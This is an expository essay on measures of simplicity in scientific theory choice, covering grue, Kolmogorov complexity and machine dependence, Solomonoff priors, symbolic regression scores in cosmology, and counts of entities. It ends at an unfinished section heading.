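# Semantic and syntactic measures of simplicity in scientific theory choice

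## What a simplicity measure is for, and what it could measure

When two theories agree with the observations about equally well, scientists commonly prefer the simpler one. The maxim that they should do so is called Occam's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, and Newton gave a version of it as the first of his rules of reasoning in the *Principia*. The preference is still common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, the editors of one volume on the subject wrote to 25 recent Nobel laureates in economics, and almost all replied that simplicity played a role in their research. There is much less agreement on what makes a theory simple. A theory can be simple on one definition and complex on another, and sometimes its rank changes on a single definition when someone rewrites the theory in different words.

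The standard example is fitting a curve to data. Sober's *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (2002) describes someone who heats a sealed pot of gas to various temperatures and measures the pressure at each. Each pair of readings is a point on a graph, and the general relation between temperature and pressure will be some line through or near the points. Fit alone can't determine which line to choose, because infinitely many lines run exactly through every point. Scientists also sometimes reject a very bumpy line that fits perfectly in favour of a smooth one that misses some points slightly. So something besides fit influences the choice, and it appears to be simplicity.

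In real science too, fit to the data can fail to decide between theories. Bunge (1961), in *The Weight of Simplicity in the Construction and Assaying of Scientific Theories*, gave the example of general relativity and Whitehead's rival theory of gravitation, which at that time accounted for the same observed facts. Scorzato (2014), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, argues more generally that anyone can improve a theory's fit by adding special assumptions for each awkward result. If fit were the only standard, Scorzato remarks, there would be no strong argument against publishing corrections to Ptolemy. A whole class of gravitational theories matches the data as precisely as general relativity does, yet physicists still regard general relativity as plainly better than most of them.

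### Three tasks

One can prefer a simpler theory because it is prettier, easier to remember or easier to test, and none of these reasons is very puzzling. Philosophers are puzzled by the practice of treating the simpler theory as more *plausible*. Sober divides this puzzle into three tasks: explaining how to measure simplicity, why it should count towards plausibility at all, and how much of it is worth giving up for a better fit. An earlier encyclopedia article, Sober's *Simplicity (in scientific theories)* (1998), calls these the descriptive, normative and weighting problems.

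Measuring simplicity is a separate task from deciding how much weight to give it against fit. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) use the same measure but weight it differently. Both score a family of curves, such as all straight lines, by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting member gives to the data and subtracting a penalty for complexity. Both measure complexity by *k*, the number of adjustable parameters in the family (two for straight lines, three for parabolas). The penalty is *k* in AIC and *k* log(*n*)/2 in BIC, where *n* is the number of data points. With a hundred data points, each extra parameter lowers the score by 1 in AIC and by about 2.3 in BIC.

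This section is about measuring simplicity, but the other two tasks constrain how it can be measured. Scientists have to trade simplicity against fit, so a full solution must quantify how much simpler one theory is than another, not just rank them. Simplicity is also supposed to bear on plausibility, so stipulating a metric is not enough. Sober holds that one has to show why simplicity should be measured that way rather than another.

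Measuring a theory's simplicity is hard because there are many things to count. In *The Simplicity of Theories*, McAllister compares the Copernican and Keplerian accounts of the solar system. Copernicus used only circles, which take fewer parameters to specify than ellipses. Kepler used ellipses, but needed fewer figures per planet to reach the same accuracy. Which theory is simpler depends on whether one counts kinds of figure or number of figures. McAllister argues that "choose the simpler theory" is not a definite instruction until someone specifies the form of simplicity as well as the degree.

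Even if everyone agreed on what to count, the count may change when the wording changes, although the theory stays the same. This is the difficulty that matters most in what follows, and we need a few definitions to state it properly.

### Sentences and propositions

A *language* here is a vocabulary together with rules for building sentences and rules that determine when those sentences are true. A *sentence* is a string of words or symbols in a language. A sentence expresses a *proposition*, which is commonly modeled as the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Two sentences are *logically equivalent* when they are true in exactly the same worlds, given the definitions of the words in them.

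Take a room with a lamp and a fan, and ignore everything else about it. There are four ways the room could be, since each device is either on or off. Now consider two sentences:

- The lamp and the fan are both on or both off.
- The lamp is on if and only if the fan is on.

Both sentences are true in the same two of the four worlds, so they are logically equivalent. They are two *formulations* of one proposition. If we add to English a verb "to match", meaning "to be in the same state", we can express the same proposition as "The lamp and the fan match", which has six words where the first formulation has eleven.

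A scientific theory is a much larger claim, with many more formulations, but the same terms apply. (Sets of worlds are admittedly a blunt instrument. Every truth of mathematics holds in all worlds, so on this picture there is only one mathematical truth. For empirical theories, which exclude some worlds and allow others, this does little harm.)

### Counting features of the claim or features of the text

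Sober observes that to want simplicity in a theory is to want to minimise something. A measure of simplicity is *semantic* if that something is a feature of what the theory's sentences say, such as the number of causes they postulate, and *syntactic* if it is a feature of the sentences themselves, such as the number of symbols or the size of the vocabulary.

Sober argues that the difference between syntactic and semantic measures matters because one proposition can be encoded in many ways, depending on the language. Length, number of axioms and size of vocabulary are features of the encoding, so a measure built on them will give different answers for the same proposition in different languages, as with the lamp and the fan. A semantic measure depends only on the proposition, so its answer does not change with the language. Sober's example is probability, which must be the same for logically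 equivalent sentences.

The argument allows semantic and syntactic measures to agree. Sober grants that, for a given semantic measure, there may be a language in which the simplest propositions are exactly those with the shortest sentences. Similarly, propositional logic has both a syntactic and a semantic definition of "B follows from A". The first requires that B can be derived from A by manipulating symbols, the second that B is true whenever A is, and the two agree in every case. A measure is semantic because it depends on meaning, even if it produces the same ranking as a syntactic measure.

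The word "semantic" has a second, potentially confusing use. Philosophers often divide simplicity into *elegance*, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and *parsimony*, the number of things or kinds of thing it postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* record that some writers, including Sober, call parsimony "semantic simplicity". Parsimony is one candidate for a semantic measure. Another is a count of changes, which also concerns the content of a theory but does not count entities.

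Elegance and parsimony also tend to conflict. When astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone had observed it, they added an object to their account of the world but avoided complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. In *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice*, De Melo (2024) finds the same conflict in metaphysics between having a small ontology and having few primitive concepts. De Melo argues that there is no way to decide which should take priority, and that an objective metric for simplicity is hard to determine.

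Mario Bunge divided simplicity along roughly these lines before Sober did. His book *The Myth of Simplicity* (1963) has one chapter on "logical simplicity" and another on "extralogical simplicity", according to the table of contents in Corazzon's *Selected bibliography on the Scientific Philosophy of Mario Bunge*. Bunge recognised epistemic and aesthetic senses of the word as well as syntactic and semantic ones, so his scheme only partly resembles Sober's two-way division.

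Scorzato doubts that semantic and syntactic measures can be kept separate. According to a footnote in the 2014 paper, any general definition of simplicity, including parsimony, becomes syntactic "in some sense" once it is made precise. This is partly right, because counting entities or causes requires a rule for what counts as one, and the rule has to be written in some vocabulary. But a definition of mass also has to be written in some vocabulary, and that does not make mass a property of text. The objection matters only if changing the rule's vocabulary changes the ranking of the theories, as it does in one well-known example.

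### Grue and bleen

The example comes from Nelson Goodman's work on induction in the 1940s and 1950s. Goodman's version depends on when someone first examines an object. Sober's is a little easier to work with and uses only a chosen date, such as the start of 2050. An object is *grue* at a time if it is green and the time is before 2050, or it is blue and the time is 2050 or later. It is *bleen* at a time if it is blue and the time is before 2050, or it is green and the time is 2050 or later.

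| | Before 2050 | From 2050 on |
|---|---|---|
| Green things are | grue | bleen |
| Blue things are | bleen | grue |

Now compare two hypotheses about emeralds:

- (H1) All emeralds are green.
- (H2) All emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that.

Every emerald examined so far fits both. H1 looks simpler, and an obvious explanation is that on H1 emeralds keep their colour while on H2 they change it. But each hypothesis has an equivalent in the new vocabulary:

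- (H1′) All emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen after that.
- (H2′) All emeralds are grue.

H1′ is logically equivalent to H1, and H2′ to H2. But emeralds now stay the same under H2′ and change under H1′. The change is in what Sober calls "gruler", which stands to grue and bleen as colour stands to green and blue.

The table can also be read in the other direction, so that "grue" and "bleen" define "green" and "blue". An object is green at a time if it is grue and the time is before 2050, or if it is bleen and the time is 2050 or later. An object is blue at a time if it is bleen and the time is before 2050, or if it is grue and the time is 2050 or later. The natural objection to "grue" is that it is a fake predicate, built from real ones with the help of a date, but somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words could object to "green" on the same grounds. The definitions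 are symmetrical, so any reason to prefer our vocabulary has to come from somewhere else.

H1 and H1′ are two formulations of the same proposition, so a measure of the content of theories should not distinguish them. H2 is a different proposition, and it has different implications from H1 for every emerald that exists after 2050. Scientists do distinguish H1 from H2, and they do not consider the choice between them close.

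### Three conditions on a measure

These comparisons suggest three requirements for a semantic measure. The literature has no settled names for them, so the labels below are only for convenience.

The **equivalence condition** requires a simplicity measure to give logically equivalent formulations the same value. This condition is hard to give up if simplicity is a guide to plausibility. H1 and H1′ are true in exactly the same circumstances, so it would be absurd to find one more plausible than the other.

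The **translation condition** requires the rule that defines the measure to give the same ranking when someone applies it in a translated vocabulary. If a person using "green" and "blue" follows the rule and finds H1 simpler than H2, a person using "grue" and "bleen" must find the same. "Count the changes" fails this condition as it stands, because the first person will count changes between green and blue, while the second will count changes between grue and bleen.

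The **discrimination condition** requires the measure to distinguish between rival hypotheses that scientists distinguish, such as H1 and H2. Without it, one could trivially satisfy the other two conditions by assigning every proposition the number 1.

A measure can satisfy the equivalence condition and still concern the text rather than the claim. For any language L that can express the propositions at issue, we can assign each proposition the length of the shortest sentence of L that expresses it. Equivalent sentences express the same proposition, and a proposition has only one minimum length in L, so equivalent sentences always get the same value, as the condition requires. But this measure only counts words, in a language we chose arbitrarily.

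Sober uses the emeralds to show how much turns on that choice. Counting words, and taking the sentences above as the shortest available, we get:

| Language L | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour words only | 4 | 10 |
| Gruler words only | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The green hypothesis comes out simpler in the first language, the grue one by the same margin in the second, and the two tie in the third. These differences are *encoding artefacts*, meaning that they come from the choice of language and not from the hypotheses. Taking the shortest sentence removes the artefacts caused by wordy formulations within a language, but not those caused by the choice between languages.

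Stipulating a single language L removes the ambiguity, as Sober says, but leaves open why simplicity should be measured in that language and not in another. If L is the language of colours, even a person who thinks in grulers can look up the shortest colour-sentence for each hypothesis and arrive at the same ranking as everyone else. But that person can equally well propose the language of grulers as L, and then we would all have to agree that the grue hypothesis is simpler. The translation condition makes us confront this question of which language to use, because it tests the rule ("find the shortest sentence in your language") and not just the numbers the rule gives once somebody has picked a language.

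When a philosopher offers a measure of simplicity as semantic, one has to check that it treats equivalent sentences alike. One also has to ask whether its rule hides a preferred vocabulary and, if so, what justifies that vocabulary. Philosophers sometimes turn to semantic notions of simplicity because of a familiar argument that a new symbol can make any theory as short as one likes. But Scorzato (2016) writes in *A simple model of scientific progress* that nobody has ever precisely defined a semantic notion that escapes the same problem.

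## How a change of language can make any theory short

The trivialisation argument aims to show that anyone can make a theory as short as they like by defining a new symbol for its content. Scorzato gives a general version, which starts with all the principles of a theory written in some language L, in the shortest known form. A new language L′ adds to L a single character, Σ, that stands for that whole text. In L′ the theory is one character long. The same can be done for every theory, so if a theory is as simple as its shortest formulation, all theories are equally simple.

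The argument has three premises:

1. For any theory T in a language L, there is a language L′ with all the vocabulary of L and one new symbol, which by itself expresses the same proposition as T.
2. The simplicity of a theory is the length of its shortest formulation.
3. L′ is as good a language as any other in which to measure T.

Premise 1 is hard to object to, because people introduce new words all the time and nothing limits how much a word can mean. Premise 2 could refer to another feature of the text, such as the number of axioms or basic terms, and the argument would still work, since the new formulation has only one of each. Most of the dispute is about premise 3.

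The argument needs a different language for each theory. An alphabet of 26 letters has only 26 one-letter sentences, so no single language can make every theory that short. If simplicity is measured by length and each theory may use the language that makes it shortest, all theories tie and the measure fails the discrimination condition. Requiring a common language breaks the tie, but the resulting ranking may be an encoding artefact.

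### Three ways to build the symbol

David Lewis gave the best-known philosophical version in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the best system of truths about the world, meaning the system that best balances simplicity and strength (how much it implies). For any system S, we can introduce a predicate F that is true of all and only the things in worlds where S holds. "Everything is F" then has one axiom and one predicate, and is true in exactly the worlds where S is true (leaving aside a world with nothing in it). Lewis pointed out that if any system can be made this simple, there is no need to trade simplicity against strength. The best system may as well imply every truth, and then every regularity is a law, however accidental. Lewis concluded that the basic vocabulary must be limited to words for natural properties.

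Lewis specified which things are F, but not how anyone could tell. In the earlier example of a room with a lamp and a fan, let S be the theory that the two are both on or both off. Someone who sees only that the lamp is on can't tell whether the lamp is F, because that depends on the fan. If S is a theory of the whole universe, a pebble is F only if S holds everywhere, and an exactly similar pebble in a world where S fails somewhere is not F. So the only way to find out whether the pebble is F is to test S, presumably in its old vocabulary. This matters a good deal if "Everything is F" is supposed to be a theory that scientists could use, but not for Lewis's purpose, which was to define what a law is.

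Richard Feynman's version, in the second volume of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* (1964), comes with instructions. Rewrite Newton's law F = ma as F − ma = 0, call the left-hand side the "mismatch" of mechanics, and square it. Do the same for every other known law, add up all the squares, and call the total U, the "unworldliness" of the situation. All of physics is then the equation U = 0. The squares are there to prevent cancellation. A mismatch of 2 in one law and −2 in another would add up to zero, but their squares add up to 8. Since no square is negative, U is zero only if every law holds. (Strictly, one also has to divide each mismatch by a unit, because a force and an electric field can't be added.)

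Finding U requires measuring forces, masses, accelerations, fields and charges, and calculating each mismatch from the old laws. Predicting anything from U = 0 requires unpacking it into those laws again. Feynman concluded that hiding complexity in the definitions of symbols isn't real simplicity, and called it a trick. The equations of electromagnetism also become very short in the four-dimensional notation of relativity, but Feynman thought that this was informative, because it reflects a symmetry of the laws. The example of U doesn't explain why its definition has to count as part of the theory, when nobody adds the definition of mass to the length of F = ma. If someone built an instrument with a dial that showed U, it would be less obvious that U = 0 is only an abbreviation.

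Scorzato gives a third version of this question. The Standard Model of particle physics agrees with all the experiments on particles, but physicists are dissatisfied with it because it has about thirty free parameters and nobody has found an elegant way to unify it with general relativity. Scorzato observes that one could remove both defects by mapping all the equations of both theories into a single variable, Ξ, and writing the law as Ξ = 0, which has no parameters.

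Scorzato's recipe for Ξ works because physicists know each equation only to a finite precision. He cuts each equation's value off after a certain number of digits and writes the values one after another as the digits of a single number. With three digits each, the values 0.412, 0.007 and 0.350 become 0.412007350. Anyone who knows the recipe can recover the separate values from Ξ. Feynman's U doesn't allow this, because many combinations of mismatches have the same total.

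A Ξ-meter would be difficult to build, but Scorzato points out that translating Ξ into familiar quantities is no harder than building the Large Hadron Collider and interpreting its collisions. Experimental scientists regularly learn to make difficult measurements, so difficulty alone doesn't disqualify a symbol. Nor can we insist on quantities that people observe without instruments, because the eye is an instrument too. However, Scorzato finds a gap in the general argument that a change of language can make any theory short. Its proponents need to show that the new symbol can always stand for something measurable, and according to Scorzato none of them has tried. Scorzato therefore proposes limiting the vocabulary to measurable quantities.

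### Charging for the definition

A more common reply is to count the definition of the new symbol as part of the theory's length. The standard way to do this uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of symbols. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

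We can apply this to theories by writing each one as a string and looking for the shortest program that outputs it. A program that prints "Ξ = 0" is very short, but it doesn't output the equations of the Standard Model. A program that does output them has to contain the definition of Ξ or something equivalent, which adds to its length.

As it stands, this measure violates the equivalence condition, because complexity belongs to strings and not to propositions. Adding a long and patternless tautology to a theory makes the string more complex but leaves the proposition unchanged. The repair is the same as for word counts, which is to give each proposition the lowest complexity of any string that expresses it. (No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so the repaired measure would be hard to use.)

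The length of a program depends on which computer runs it. One programming language may have a built-in command for an operation that takes fifty lines in another. In the theory, a computer is an idealised machine whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. A *universal* machine can imitate every other machine if it first receives a suitable string of instructions. So for any universal machines U and V, there is a string, called a *compiler*, that makes U process the rest of its input exactly as V would. K_U(s) denotes the complexity of the string s on machine U.

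By the *invariance theorem*, the choice of universal machine changes complexities by at most a constant. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that K_U(s) and K_V(s) differ by at most c, for every string s. The proof is short, and Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a version of it. Let x be the shortest compiler that makes U imitate V, and let p be the shortest program that makes V output s. If U receives x followed by p, it also outputs s. The shortest program for s on U can't be longer than this one, so

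K_U(s) ≤ (length of x) + K_V(s).

Swapping U and V gives the reverse inequality, with a compiler x′ that makes V imitate U. So the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer compiler, and neither compiler depends on s.

This result is enough for some purposes. If both compilers are shorter than 1,000 bits, for example, the choice of machine hardly matters to a scientist studying how the complexity of a growing body of data increases into the millions of bits.

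### Two theories that change places

The constant matters much more when we compare two particular theories. Let T1 have a complexity of 100 bits on machine U, and T2 a complexity of 300 bits. Now build a machine V that works as follows:

- If the program is the single bit 1, V outputs T2.
- If the program starts with 0, V hands the rest of it to U and outputs whatever U outputs.

V is universal, because it can do anything U can do with one extra bit of program. The shortest program for T2 on V is 1 bit long. The shortest program for T1 on V is a 0 followed by the 100-bit program that produces T1 on U.

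| | T1 | T2 | Simpler theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine U | 100 bits | 300 bits | T1 |
| Machine V | 101 bits | 1 bit | T2 |

V shortens T2 in the same way that Ξ shortens the Standard Model. The definition is now part of the machine, so it doesn't count towards the length of the program.

This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which guarantees that for any two machines, one constant bounds the difference in description length for all strings. No single constant does this for all pairs of machines. U needs a compiler of at least 299 bits to imitate V, because the compiler and one more bit must be enough to produce T2. The constant for this pair is therefore at least 299, which is more than the difference between the theories on U.

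The theorem does guarantee that if T1 is simpler than T2 on one machine by more than the combined length of the two compilers, T1 is simpler on the other machine too. In the example, the difference on U is 200 bits and the compilers total at least 300, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same order on the other machine. If everyone already agreed on a list of reasonable machines with short compilers between them, they could trust any large enough difference. But for any two theories, some universal machine off the list reverses their order.

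Müller gives a more extreme example. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and builds a machine that outputs the resulting string when it receives a single 0. The chance of producing this string from random input is about 1 in 2^1,000,000 on an ordinary machine, but more than one half on the special machine. Scorzato concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is well suited to studying how descriptions in a fixed language grow as data accumulate, but it can't compare different theories of the same data if each theory may come with its own preferred language.

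### The search for a natural machine

V looks rigged, and a natural response is to exclude machines like it, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with V without just assuming that U is the right machine. One promising difference is that V needs only one bit to imitate U, while U needs at least 299 bits to imitate V, an asymmetry that was absent between green and grue.

Müller tried to turn this difference into a measure of naturalness. He considered a universal machine fed with random bits. Some of these bits may act as a compiler, making the machine behave like a different one from then on. Later bits may turn it into yet another machine, and so on, in a random walk through the universal machines. If machines like V are hard to imitate, the walk should rarely visit them. If the walk also spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares (a *stationary distribution*)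 would show how natural each machine is. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give a measure that depends on no particular machine.

Unfortunately, Müller also proved that there is no stationary distribution. The proof constructs an endless series of universal machines, M1, M2, M3, …, in which each step to the next machine is more likely than the one before. M1 reads one random bit and becomes M2 with probability 1/2. M2 reads two random bits and becomes M3 with probability 3/4, and the next step has probability 7/8. The probability of following the series forever is at least 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which is about 0.29. A walk with such a high chance of never returning can't settle into fixed shares. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

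Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but someone has to choose the set, and Müller shows that there is no unique best choice. Relabelling the outputs of all the machines in any such set by a computable rule gives another set that works just as well but assigns the probabilities to different strings.

Müller thinks any other attempt would fail for the same reason, because strings can describe the same objects in different ways. For example, a physicist can record the state of a box of gas by listing either the particles' positions or their velocities first. A computable rule turns each record into the other, and the two records can differ in complexity.

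Grue is another example of relabelling. Suppose someone records the colour of emeralds each year, writing 0 for green and 1 for blue. If all emeralds are green, the record is an unbroken row of 0s. If they are all grue, it is a row of 0s that changes to 1s in 2050. Someone who writes 0 for grue and 1 for bleen gets the opposite result. The two people could use the same machine and still disagree about which hypothesis has the simpler record. So even if we found the one natural machine, we would also need a natural code to rank H1 above H2.

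Müller's theorem covers only one method of weighting machines, and the claim that all other methods must fail rests on an informal argument. That argument assumes that a machine-independent measure would have to treat all codes alike. Someone with a good reason to prefer one code could reject this assumption, but the reason would have to come from outside the theory of computation, where all universal machines have equal standing.

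Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call Müller's attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. They also consider the simpler proposal of choosing a reference machine and admitting only machines with short compilers to and from it, but observe that this just moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. T1 and T2 illustrate this. T1 is simpler on every machine whose compilers to and from U are shorter than 50 bits, because its 200-bit advantage on U exceeds the combined length of any two such compilers. But T2 is simpler on every machine equally close to V, because its advantage on V is 100 bits.

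### Whether evidence makes the choice harmless

Some defenders of Kolmogorov complexity accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary but argue that it does no lasting harm. Their argument concerns a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. A *prior* assigns probabilities to hypotheses before the evidence comes in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) sets out the proposal and its problems. Solomonoff's prior for a string is roughly the probability that a universal machine will produce output beginning with that string if a coin toss determines each bit of its input. The tosses produce a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the probability. The prior is the sum of these probabilities over all the minimal programs that produce the string.

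With such a prior, the choice of machine greatly affects the initial odds. If we count only the shortest program for each theory, a scientist with machine U starts with odds of 2^200 to 1 in favour of T1, while one with machine V starts with odds of 2^100 to 1 in favour of T2. Neth makes the same point about predictions. After a long row of 0s, a "natural" machine will favour another 0, but a "gruesome" one will favour a 1. The difference depends on which operations are basic in each machine's programming language.

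Defenders reply that evidence eventually overrides these differences. Suppose that T1 predicts each new observation with certainty and T2 gives it a probability of one half. Each correct prediction then doubles the odds in favour of T1. After 101 of them, even the scientist with machine V thinks that T1 is more likely. More generally, the invariance theorem implies that no Solomonoff prior gives probability zero to anything that has positive probability under another. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the predictions of any two of these priors will almost certainly converge as the data accumulate.

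However, this defence can't yet justify preferring green to grue. No emerald examined before 2050 can change the relative odds of H1 and H2, but scientists already prefer H1. Neth likewise notes that convergence gives no reason to expect more green emeralds after seeing any finite number of them.

Neth's main objection starts from the fact that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, even after someone has chosen a machine. Defenders usually reply that computers can approximate it, for instance by limiting the time they spend looking for short programs. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the defence from convergence.

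The argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam from 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, the construction builds a sequence of bits one at a time. If the prior assigns a 1 a probability below one half, given the earlier bits, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Each bit therefore has a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the whole sequence shrinks to zero. A computer can also calculate the sequence, because each bit depends only on the prior and the earlier bits. So every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence.

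The pattern depends on the prior. A prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives probability zero to an endless row of 0s, but another computable prior can give the same row a high probability. If two approximations to Solomonoff's prior differ in this way, the convergence theorem does not apply to them. Their probabilities may differ forever, and more evidence may even drive them further apart. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same patterns, but this would give up the ability to learn any computable pattern, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to have. Neth's dilemma is that one can have either a prior that guarantees convergence but that nobody can use, or a usable prior that may always depend on the original choice of machine.

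One can still say that the approximations are only tools and that the scientist's real prior is the uncomputable one. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior but leaves the question open. I think the dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to use the prior.

Even if convergence were guaranteed, it wouldn't show that simplicity is a guide to truth. The scientist with machine V has the same guarantee as the scientist with machine U, despite starting out strongly in favour of the theory that U ranks as more complex. The guarantee depends on giving every computable pattern some probability, whichever patterns get the most. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Tom Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument that Solomonoff's method justifies Occam's razor and similarly concludes that it doesn't justify the razor. The apparent preference for simplicity is better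 understood as an assumption of "effectiveness", roughly that the patterns in the data are computable.

In the more recent *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents the approach as an attempt to satisfy two plausible computability requirements at once, and generalises Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails. Sterkenburg also remains critical of the idea that the approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor.

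### Scoring formulas in cosmology

Scientists sometimes have to choose a language and calculate with it, as in *symbolic regression*, a method for finding a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a given formula, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches through different formulas. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) developed a version that searches every formula up to a certain size. The user chooses a set of basic operators, such as addition, multiplication and powers, and the program builds and scores all possible formulas with up to ten symbols.

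The score is the amount of information it takes to transmit the data with the help of the formula, so a lower score is better. Bartlett and colleagues measure it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and all logarithms are to base e:

L = −log P + k log n + Σ log cⱼ − (p/2) log 3 + Σ (½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θᵢ|)

P is the probability of the data according to the formula, with its parameters at their best-fitting values. The formula contains k symbols, of which n are different, and each symbol takes log n nats to specify. The cⱼ are whole-number constants, such as exponents. There are p adjustable parameters θᵢ, and Iᵢᵢ measures how precisely the data determine each of them. A parameter that must be stated very precisely therefore takes more nats to specify.

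The terms k log n and Σ log cⱼ measure how complicated the formula is, and they depend on the available operators. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, gives the example of tan(x), which equals sin(x)/cos(x). If the operators include tan, the formula has two different symbols, and k log n is 2 log 2 = 1.39 nats. If they include only sin, cos and division, it has five symbols, four of them different, and k log n is 5 log 4 = 6.93 nats. Desmond also shows that these terms amount to a prior probability for the formula. On that reading, the same function is 256 times as probable in the first language as in the second.

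Bartlett and colleagues applied their method to the expansion of the universe. One of their data sets has 32 measurements of the expansion rate H at different redshifts z, where a higher redshift corresponds to an earlier time. With x = 1 + z, the standard cosmological model implies that H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³, where the first term represents dark energy and the second represents matter. This formula ranked 39th, with a score of 23.51, while H² = θ₀x² ranked first, with 16.39.

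The operators included multiplication and powers, but no special operator for cubes. The cost of the standard formula depends on how one writes x³:

| Way of writing x³ | Symbols (k) | Different symbols (n) | Cost of the formula in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| x · x · x | 9 | 4 | 9 log 4 = 12.48 |
| pow(x, 3) | 7 | 5 | 7 log 5 + log 3 = 12.36 |
| cube(x) | 6 | 5 | 6 log 5 = 9.66 |

The published score uses x · x · x for the cube. Bartlett and colleagues report that writing it as pow(x, 3) would improve the formula's rank slightly, from 39th to 38th. Adding an operator for cubes would reduce the score much further, to about 20.7, without changing the fit to the data. The formula in fifth place scores 20.60.

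We can also repeat the trick with Ξ by adding an operator with three inputs that turns θ₀, θ₁ and x into the whole standard formula, θ₀ + θ₁x³. (The published method uses operators with at most two inputs, but the score doesn't require this.) The formula then has four symbols, three of them different, which contribute 4 log 3 = 4.39 nats to its total. That total falls to about 15.4, which beats the winner's 16.39. A supporter of θ₀x² can respond with an operator that turns θ₀ and x into θ₀x². Its symbols then contribute 3 log 3 = 3.30 nats, its total is about 14.2, and it wins again.

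These new operators add little to the score because it doesn't include their definitions. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the sender would have to communicate the operator set in advance, which would take some extra information. Counting that information would stop the crudest tricks. But the sender would have to define the operators in some more basic language, and the amount added to the score would depend on that language, just as the length of a program depends on the machine.

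The choice of operators doesn't always change the result. Desmond reports a search for the formula that governs inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion in the early universe. Two different operator sets produced the same winner, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the field that drives the expansion. Desmond thinks a sensible physical theory is unlikely to lead to this formula. With a different prior, which favours combinations of operators common in published theories of inflation, the two sets produced different winners.

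More data also reduce the influence of the operators, because the fit counts for more. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by simulating measurements in a universe where the standard formula is true. At current precision, that formula would need about a thousand measurements to get the best score. If the measurements were twice as precise, a few hundred would be enough.

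## Counting entities, causes, changes and primitive concepts

A natural way to measure a theory's simplicity is to count what it posits. A theory might be simpler because it posits fewer individual things, fewer kinds of thing, fewer causes or fewer changes. Unlike the length of a formula, the number of particles in the universe doesn't depend on the choice of operators. All of these counts concern content, so they seem likely to satisfy the equivalence condition. But each count needs a rule for what qualifies as a single thing, kind, cause or change.

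### Kinds and individuals

David Lewis distinguished *qualitative parsimony* (positing few kinds of thing) from *quantitative parsimony* (positing few individual things). In 1973 he endorsed the first but recognised "no presumption whatever" in favour of the second. On this view, a theory that posits a billion stars is no worse than one that posits a thousand, as long as it needs no extra kinds.

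Nolan's *Quantitative Parsimony* (1997) replied with two cases from the history of science. The first concerns beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. In the 1920s and 1930s physicists were puzzled because the nucleus lost more energy than the electron carried away. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected neutral particle carried the rest, and Enrico Fermi developed this into the theory of the neutrino. Two particles, each with half the missing energy, would have explained the observations equally well, and so would seventeen million with tiny shares. Each of these theories adds exactly one new kind of particle. Yet Pauli and Fermi did not seriously consider more than one particle per decay. If the number were irrelevant, Nolan argues, they should have stayed agnostic about it.

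The second case is Amedeo Avogadro's explanation of why two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen produce two volumes of steam. Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. There are then twice as many steam molecules as there were oxygen molecules, so each oxygen molecule must split in two. Any even number of atoms per oxygen molecule would allow this, and Avogadro chose the minimum, two. André-Marie Ampère later proposed four, for geometrical reasons that other chemists came to reject.

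Nolan shows that a weaker rule, which forbids only entities that explain nothing, isn't enough to explain these choices. In the theory with seventeen million neutrinos, each one carries some of the missing energy, so removing any of them would leave some of that energy unexplained. Nolan also argues that we should count individuals separately for each kind. Someone who believes that numbers exist already accepts infinitely many things, so the total is infinite whether a decay produces one neutrino or seventeen million.

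Nolan admits he has no general explanation of why fewer is better. Jansson and Tallant (2016), in *Quantitative parsimony*, offer a probabilistic justification, but only for particular episodes of theory choice.

Nolan's cases make it plausible that scientists care how many things a theory posits, but they don't help us choose which kinds to count. A count of individuals also depends on that choice if individuals are counted kind by kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a new particle is a new kind if it consists of familiar parts in a new arrangement, and whether a new sub-species of spider should count as much as a new kind of matter. The emeralds raise the same problem. If green things and blue things are kinds, H1 (all emeralds are green) posits one kind of emerald and H2 (all emeralds are grue) posits two. If grue things and bleen things are the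 kinds, H1 posits two and H2 posits one. If neither division counts, both hypotheses posit only emeralds, and they tie.

### Reading a theory's posits off its quantifiers

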